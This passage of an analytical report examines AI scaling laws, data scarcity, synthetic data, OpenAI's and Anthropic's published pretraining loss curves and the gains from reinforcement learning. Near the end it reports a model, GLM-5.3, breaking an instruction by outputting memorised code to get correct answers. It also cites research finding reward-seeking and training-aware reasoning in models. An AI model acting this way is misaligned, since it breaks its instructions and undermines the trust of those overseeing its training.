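This uncertainty grows as researchers extend the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. At scales up to 300 times the largest run, the most and least optimistic fits differed by 14 to 146 times in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread comes from software that fails to find the best fit, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold. A company therefore can't use a scaling law fitted to small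 runs to predict whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will be worth the money.

The advice about balancing model size and the amount of training text is much more reliable than the long-range forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still held under several changes to the data and method.

Errors in useful work can also keep falling after a model's loss reaches its floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a scaling law from information theory in which the floor is the uncertainty about an output that the input does not resolve. Many programs can satisfy the same specification with different variable names and layouts, so a model can't predict the exact text of one of them, but it can still write a program that works every time. With a factual question or a medical diagnosis,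 some of the uncertainty comes from missing information, which a search or another test can supply. For creative writing, Majumdar argues, part of the uncertainty is permanent because readers disagree about what is good. Scores on public tests fit this pattern. On mathematics tests where the leading models' scores have converged, they are near 100%, while on most writing tests they have converged well below that.

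### Better algorithms move the curve

Chinchilla was itself an algorithmic improvement, since it got better results than Gopher from the same compute by allocating it differently. Most such improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by about the same proportion at every scale, so the next tenfold increase in compute still removes the same share of the removable loss. For example, Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, improves compute efficiency by about 40% at every scale.

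*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that growing a model during training saves a larger share of compute at larger scales. Instead of using a fixed stack of layers, as a standard model does, Chen and colleagues started with a shallower model and made it deeper partway through training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and at 1.2 × 10²¹ it needed 1.8 times as much. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵.

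With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 2.7 times the compute would remove about a sixth of the removable loss, which is useful but would not end diminishing returns. This favorable projection also extends about 8,000 times beyond the largest run trained for the study, so Mlodozeniec and Frei's warning applies to it too. The result mainly shows that the exponents in a scaling law are specific to a particular way of building models. Researchers had widely assumed that design changes would not affect them.

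### A forecast in dollars

In *Scaling AI* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. The failure rate would therefore fall from 35% to 25%, 20% and then 10%, so each tenfold rise in spending removes between a fifth and a third of the remaining failures. This is similar to the pattern in the Chinchilla formula, where a tenfold rise removes a third of the remaining loss.

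These figures were out of date when CSET published them, at least as a forecast of how well AI would write programs. The centre noted that record pass rates already exceeded them because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. The gap has widened since, as developers have added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Nobody has spent close to a trillion dollars on one training run, so CSET's highest cost estimates remain untested. The estimates still give a fair idea of how expensive progress would be with pretraining alone.

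CSET also saw early signs that the compute used to train the largest models was growing more slowly, and it was partly right. Transformer reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, shows that training compute for notable models is still rising, and estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

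### How much text is left

Under the Chinchilla formula, using more compute efficiently requires more training text. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the size that would have continued the trend of earlier GPT models, needs about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Stanford HAI reports that developers were already training leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, though several of the biggest no longer disclose the figure.

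Many developers use far more text than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training that Llama model took only slightly more compute than training Chinchilla but used more than ten times as much text. On the corrected constants, this gives a worse training result, leaving 0.205 of removable loss instead of 0.157. But twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and a company also has to pay to run the finished model. A model with a ninth of the parameters is much cheaper to run, so demand for cheap chatbots uses up text faster than the scaling laws alone would suggest.

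Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. Stanford HAI's summary of Epoch's projections says that, under certain assumptions, training sets will grow as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032. This is called exhaustion, but the same text can still be used to train later models. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, claimed in a livestream reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* that AI training had already used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". That is hard to reconcile with what companies have done since. In July 2026, *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, described AI companies buying used books in orders of between 1,000 and a million copies. Booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months.

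The scaling formula allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a developer's supply of text stopped growing at 58 trillion tokens. At 10²⁷ operations the removable loss is 0.042. Spending ten times the compute on a larger model alone would remove about 30% of it, compared with 34% if the text could grow too. Another tenfold increase would remove only 19% of the remainder, again compared with 34%. By then the model would have one token for every five parameters, a range where the formula fits badly. Besiroglu and colleagues set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. In Majumdar's version of the law, loss depends only on whichever resource is scarcer, so once text is scarcer, a larger model would not reduce the loss at all.

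With a fixed supply of text, the gains from larger models would shrink gradually at first and severely later. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on the opposite case, adding text while keeping the model's size fixed. A one-layer model with 2.4 million trainable parameters needed only about 30% of the available news text to reach about 90% of the accuracy it achieved with all of it. A model that small proves little about large ones, but the result shows the same need to increase model size and text together.

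The shortage is worse in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Better text can also make up for some of the shortage. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study that found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better. Stanford HAI credits the removal of duplicates and low-quality text for the performance of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It calls the two models' results comparable on several tests. That is generous for at least one of them, since its own chart of a 2025 mathematics competition gives an Olmo 3 model 78% and Grok 4 93%.

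### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula does not cover repeated text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that all of the Chinchilla runs used their text only once. A developer who runs out of new text before compute can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which a repeated token is worth less than a new one. According to Wiegand and colleagues' summary of that work, repetition helps for a limited number of epochs, and then its value drops sharply.

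The main obstacle is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Larger models have more room to memorise, so they can overfit more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case in which compute keeps growing while the text stays fixed. According to Chen and colleagues, Kim's team found that larger models need more weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. Developers have to choose it again for each model size.

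Chen and colleagues instead trained models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens and passed the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. These models needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a carefully tuned standard model. The training text was 14,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the exact saving may not carry over to larger datasets. But the experiment shows that the value of repeated text depends on the model's design, and researchers have only recently begun to design for it.

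### Training on text written by models

The other possible source of text is the models themselves, but Shumailov and colleagues showed the danger of this in *Nature*. According to *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article about their study in the Korean business publication 아시아경제, models that learned repeatedly from AI-generated data lost track of the original data within a few generations and began to produce gibberish, with rare cases disappearing first. The article compares this effect, known as model collapse, to photocopying a photocopy.

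When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a particular rare disease, and that a model writes 5,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the right proportion, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 mentions the disease. The successor then learns nothing about the disease and can't include it in the text it writes for later models.

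That argument assumes that the model's writing replaces the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can keep the human text and add the model's writing to it. The document about the disease then stays in every training set, whatever the models leave out. Stanford HAI's 2025 index reported findings that this can avoid collapse, but that adding more synthetic text does not necessarily improve a model. Avoiding collapse therefore does not show that synthetic text can make up for the missing human text.

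The 2026 edition found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished models did not outperform those trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for smaller models and for narrow tasks such as classifying documents or writing code. Results are better in post-training, where several 2025 studies found that synthetic examples improved reasoning and the handling of long texts. One likely reason is that developers can often check a synthetic mathematics solution or program before using it. For ordinary prose, Musk's question of how a developer would know whether the model had made up the answer is still a good one.

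Synthetic text also reaches pretraining by accident. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has produced about half of newly published online content since January 2025. Developers who collect new web pages therefore get a mix of human and AI writing, and have to spend more on filtering.

### Which limits bind now

A shortage of text has not yet stopped the leading developers from improving pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before, which would be surprising if the company had no useful training data left. However, that loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so it shows less about other kinds of text. According to Transformer, a shortage of chips, not text, kept OpenAI from a much larger training run in 2025.

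For now the shortage of text mostly raises costs. Amazon licensed articles from the *New York Times* in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly talking to news publishers by the middle of the year. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the data company Snorkel AI tripled its valuation within a year to more than $3.5 billion after moving from selling labelling tools to selling finished training data. It also describes a company that pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, because developers of humanoid robots need records of movement that the web does not contain.

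Records of expert work are the hardest data to replace. Web pages contain little of what doctors, engineers and lawyers know from practice, and recording that knowledge takes their time. For a model that finds patients with HER2-positive disease, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for sorting medical records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model identified this disease type, which doctors use in choosing cancer treatment, with 93% accuracy. A company can buy such data one task at a time, but its cost does not fall as the cost of copying web pages did.

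## Did pretraining hit a wall in 2024 and 2025?

Scaling laws predict that gains will shrink, but they don't predict when gains will stop. Since 2022, critics, journalists and one of OpenAI's founders have said that pretraining, or deep learning as a whole, had reached its limit or soon would. For years nobody outside the leading companies could check these claims, because the companies treated pretraining loss as a trade secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, so outsiders can now check the earlier claims against them.

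### The claims of 2022 and 2024

Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's best-known model. He argued that neural networks suit tasks where a rough answer will do but are unreliable where mistakes are costly. He also warned that scaling laws were only observed patterns that might not hold forever. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic software, which works with explicit rules and facts.

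GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large improvement. Its loss on OpenAI's test is about 0.91, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5. METR, a Berkeley group that estimates how long a task models can complete, found a similar jump. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a human programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take four minutes. Marcus's essay set no date or threshold for the wall, so GPT-4 does not strictly refute it, and his complaint about reliability applied to GPT-4 as well. His proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic systems has held up better than his claim of a wall. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, joins a neural network to a symbolic proof checker.

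The claims of late 2024 concerned only pretraining. In November The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting disappointing results from their next models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered on X that "there is no wall".

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Sutskever had a commercial reason to favour ideas over size, since his company could not match OpenAI's spending. He also dated the age of scaling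 to the 2010s in 2024, but to 2020 through 2025 a year later.

By early 2025 the claim had appeared in writing about regulation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thought that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were instead having models reason for longer. He observed that the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were all about to pass or revise AI laws, which mostly assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable systems.

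For released models, the losses that companies have since published largely support the 2024 reports. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists many of the values. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a loss of 0.904, barely better than GPT-4's 0.91. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test.

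Three identical losses in a row probably mean that Anthropic gave one pretrained model, or near copies of it, three rounds of post-training. OpenAI's o1 also has the same loss as GPT-4o, so several points on these curves are probably not separate attempts at better pretraining. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. A flat loss can mean that larger runs stopped helping, or that nobody released a model from a larger run.

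### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence on whether pretraining hit a wall. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and confirmed that it was the model known internally as Orion. It was larger than its predecessors and had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, so its results came mostly from pretraining.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, 0.028 below GPT-4o's. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 got 137 and GPT-4o got 127. The larger run therefore improved both prediction and general ability. But o1, released two months earlier, had scored 142.5 without any improvement in loss, because OpenAI had trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because training a model to reason was by then a cheaper way to get a better one. It was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers that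 July.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it underwhelming, and Marcus called it overdue and overhyped. It was a poor test of scaling, because Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A participant in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread, guessed from its price and speed that it was about the size of GPT-4.1. Another participant asked how anyone could judge its speed when ChatGPT sends each question to one of several models, and someone replied that developers can call the model directly.

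GPT-5 was not a sign of a stall either. Lee gives a time horizon of 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5, which came out only eight months later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Progress on tests was thus unusually fast in the months when people reported a wall, though the gains came mainly from outside pretraining.

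### What OpenAI measured

Jakub Pachocki's figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each base model, before reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki chose code because his researchers rely on that measure most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability.

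Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, which makes the losses easier to interpret. A program can store text using a model's predictions, with fewer bits for tokens the model rated as more likely. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so dividing log-perplexity by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the average number of bits per token. The table converts some of OpenAI's values this way and adds the capability scores that 凤凰网 lists.

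| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 1.30 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 1.30 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 176.4 |
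| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 1.06 | |

The fall in perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14 over four years is larger than it looks because it applies to every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the code that programmers wrote a probability e^(100 × 0.15), or more than three million, times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

OpenAI's staff had been giving their models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at about 0.76 on the scale began to solve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that no one had forecast which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

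### Three slow years, then a steep fall

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR fitted two straight lines to them, joined at the date that best fit the data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Going from GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier pace, but takes just under one at the later pace. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times, according to 凤凰网.

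Even the slower trend line makes the early years look steadier than they were. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01. GPT-4.5 did better, but OpenAI did not build its next models on it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, one of the 2026 recovery models, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. Part of the steep fall therefore returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached a year earlier with a model that was too expensive to keep.

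OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years, so the November 2024 reports of a plateau had a real basis. Pretraining then improved faster than at any time since GPT-3.5, so the plateau was not a permanent limit.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka disputes that pretraining plateaued at all. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he cites OpenAI's chart as support for what he had been writing since 2025, that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention. He is right about the largest model at each date, because GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4, but the line for the models that most people used is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

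A flat loss counts as a plateau, and so supports the argument for an AI winter, only if compute keeps rising. GPT-5 seems to have used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and the one model known for its size had a clearly lower loss. The flat loss in those years is therefore weak evidence that larger runs had stopped working.

### How far to trust the curve

The test text is the most obvious weakness. Code is more regular than prose, and OpenAI's codebase reflects one company's habits. A developer could lower this loss by raising the share of code in the training data, without making the model better at history or medicine, and Raschka mentions that companies are still tuning that share. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text is small. The size matters less for comparing models, since every model is tested on the same code. The greater danger is that this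 code is unusual in some way that favours the newer models.

A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text splits into fewer of them and each one is harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old vocabulary and 950 under the new. A loss of 0.904 per new token would total about 859 for the file, or 0.859 per old token. GPT-4o would then be a real improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 that the chart didn't show. The 5% difference is hypothetical, and the true difference for code may be smaller. The new tokenizer would not explain the later fall, which began almost two years after the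 switch.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, has a broader worry that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but cannot rule it out. An argument that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan makes for another purpose gives the worry some support. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that developers can worsen a model's pretraining loss without making the finished product worse, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of a run or by adding a second training objective. Even formatting a test file differently from the training data can raise the loss. Kaplan worries that companies might deliberately raise the loss to get around a limit on it, but ordinary changes to the training recipe could move the curve in the same way. These changes seem unlikely to explain all of a fall as large as 0.14, especially since the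 models also began solving problems that mathematicians had left open.

The floor is unknown too, and it affects how large the recent gain was. If even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.6 on this code, GPT-4 was 0.31 above the floor and GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed almost half of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.3, it has removed only about a quarter. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the removable loss. A floor of 0.6 then implies that OpenAI raised its effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) about 40-fold after GPT-4, and a floor of 0.3 implies about a fivefold rise. Both numbers are rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to general text, not code, but the same curve is compatible with either a huge technical advance or a modest one.

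OpenAI's chart plots losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would also help judge the second step of the winter argument. A steep fall over time could come from much larger runs, in which case returns to compute may be diminishing as the formulas predict, or from better methods at a similar size.

METR fitted two joined lines, which have four adjustable numbers, to the only 13 points OpenAI published, so the exact date of the bend and the exact ratio of 7.1 are less certain than the bend itself. METR also observed, according to 凤凰网, that the Epoch index did not accelerate by anything close to the same factor. The table also shows no speedup in capability. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose 27 points in 19 months while loss fell by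 0.141. The mathematical results fit Pachocki's prediction of larger leaps near the floor, but the index does not yet show such leaps.

### A second company's curve

Until December, all of this evidence came from one company. Then Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's because it tests on different data. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

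The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November, which makes the fall since April about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the early rate. 凤凰网 describes the curve as dropping sharply in 2026.

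Anthropic also had a flat stretch, but it lasted only months, and its later speed-up is much smaller than OpenAI's. If the whole field had discovered a new way to pretrain in early 2026, both curves should have steepened by similar amounts. OpenAI's sevenfold change looks more like one company catching up after a bad period. Google, the third of the leading American developers, had not published a curve by early December.

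### Why the loss began to fall faster

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, fills in a likely history. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, as people who follow the industry widely knew. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra is then five or six months, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. That leaves time for OpenAI to solve its problems with pretraining, apply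 two years of accumulated ideas, and use chips it already had for a series of larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

This account fits OpenAI's footnote and the gentler bend in Anthropic's curve. It also makes a straight-line forecast risky, because a backlog of ideas runs out. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027, the edge of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. If it keeps falling well beyond that, contributions from AI will be a better explanation than a backlog. But a new flat stretch would not necessarily mean a technical limit. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security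 and alignment.

Anthropic improved its models without ever larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. That is under a tenth of the 10²⁷ that would have continued the old GPT trend. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than compute. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

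Sutskever therefore looks half right. Pretraining continued after the supply of new web text stopped growing quickly, and its results improved faster in 2026 than in the year he declared a plateau. But OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute much of the improvement to research, which is close to what he meant by a return to an age of research.

### The AI100 panel's verdict

By 10 November 2026, twelve days before OpenAI published its losses, an expert panel had reached a more pessimistic view of scaling. The panel belonged to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes a report every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces its main findings. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that scaling "is running into data and compute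 constraints" and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and inference compute.

The 12 panellists of Stanford's 100-year AI study, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, think that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

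Much of this agrees with the companies' figures. If compute is expensive and algorithms are improving, one would expect models trained with under 10²⁶ operations, and the shift to reasoning did sustain progress through 2024 and 2025. The panel's account fits 2026 less well, because pretraining began to improve faster again, though the panel had warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. A constraint can also raise costs without stopping progress, and the panel did not predict a stop. Its last finding is that the pace of progress over the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising.

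## What has reinforcement learning added, and does it meet limits of its own?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, but its finished models kept getting better. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and from the longer reasoning that this training made useful. The fourth step of the winter argument is that no other method can take over when pretraining slows, so it depends on how much reinforcement learning can still improve models.

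### How the training works

OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose parameters anyone could download. In this training, a program replaces human raters. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes the method as reinforcing task-solving behaviour based on its outcomes.

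1. The training software gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as "How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11?" The answer is 130.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the software picks tokens at random. Each attempt contains some reasoning, often thousands of tokens of it, and a final answer.
3. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with 130 and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, the verifier would run the code against a set of tests.
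4. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, attempt i gets the weight

   aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

   where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
5. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive weights become more probable and the tokens in attempts with negative weights become less probable.
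6. The adjusted model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody shows the model how to reason, but if attempts that double-check a calculation succeed more often than attempts that don't, double-checking becomes more common. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why Patel defended pretraining as a starting point.

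A single score for a whole attempt is also a crude signal, because an attempt can contain a wrong step and still reach 130. Training then strengthens the wrong step along with the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which score only the result, from process rewards, which score individual steps. Process rewards give more guidance, but they require a way to judge each step, which is harder to build than a check that a number equals 130.

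By 2026 developers were applying the same cycle to agents. Instead of a problem, the model gets an environment, a simulated workspace with files, programs and an assigned task. It might open a file, run a command, read the error message and try something else, taking hundreds of such steps before the verifier inspects the result. Attempts vary enormously in length, so chips sit idle if the training software waits for the slowest. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Z.ai, describes separating the software that produces attempts from the software that trains on them, so that both can keep running. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a later version of the recipe trains on attempts one at a time and splits long records into compacted segments.

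Two Z.ai models released about two months apart also provide an unusually clean comparison of the effect of post-training. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, which sets tasks at a command line, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* quotes the company as crediting more environments, more varied tasks and more compute, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra compute.

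### Rewards for outcomes

The argument for an AI winter begins with the claim that developers train language models to predict text, not to reach goals. That is true of base models but no longer of the models that companies sell. During agent training, a model that deletes a file at step 40 must work without it at step 41, and the final state of the workspace determines how the model's parameters change. Passing a task's tests is an explicit goal, although it lasts only for that task.

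But training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, which can differ from what the developer wanted. To test whether GLM-5.3 follows instructions, the security company Irregular told it not to output code reproduced from memory. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular's researchers warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A July 2026 paper listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page found that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their production models increases reward-seeking, which means doing whatever a model takes its grader to reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), also from Apollo Research,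 reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models, apparently to protect what it takes to be its developers' goals.

These are safety problems, and they may make the models less useful to customers. They are also hard to explain if the systems only continue text.

### Did progress speed up?

If reinforcement learning had only replaced the gains that pretraining no longer provided, progress would have continued at its old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to classify data.

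Some curve will fit any set of points, so Epoch tested how well eight candidates predicted later results. The candidates ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each one to the early data, measured its error over the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

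Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and cannot use outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the pace of progress could be hard to detect.

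Epoch cannot say how much of the acceleration reinforcement learning caused, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch's earlier analysis also estimated that the faster trend in its index began in April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Either that date is a little early or something else, such as better programming data, started the acceleration.

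### Work without an answer key

All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A program can't mark a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with a patient as right or wrong.

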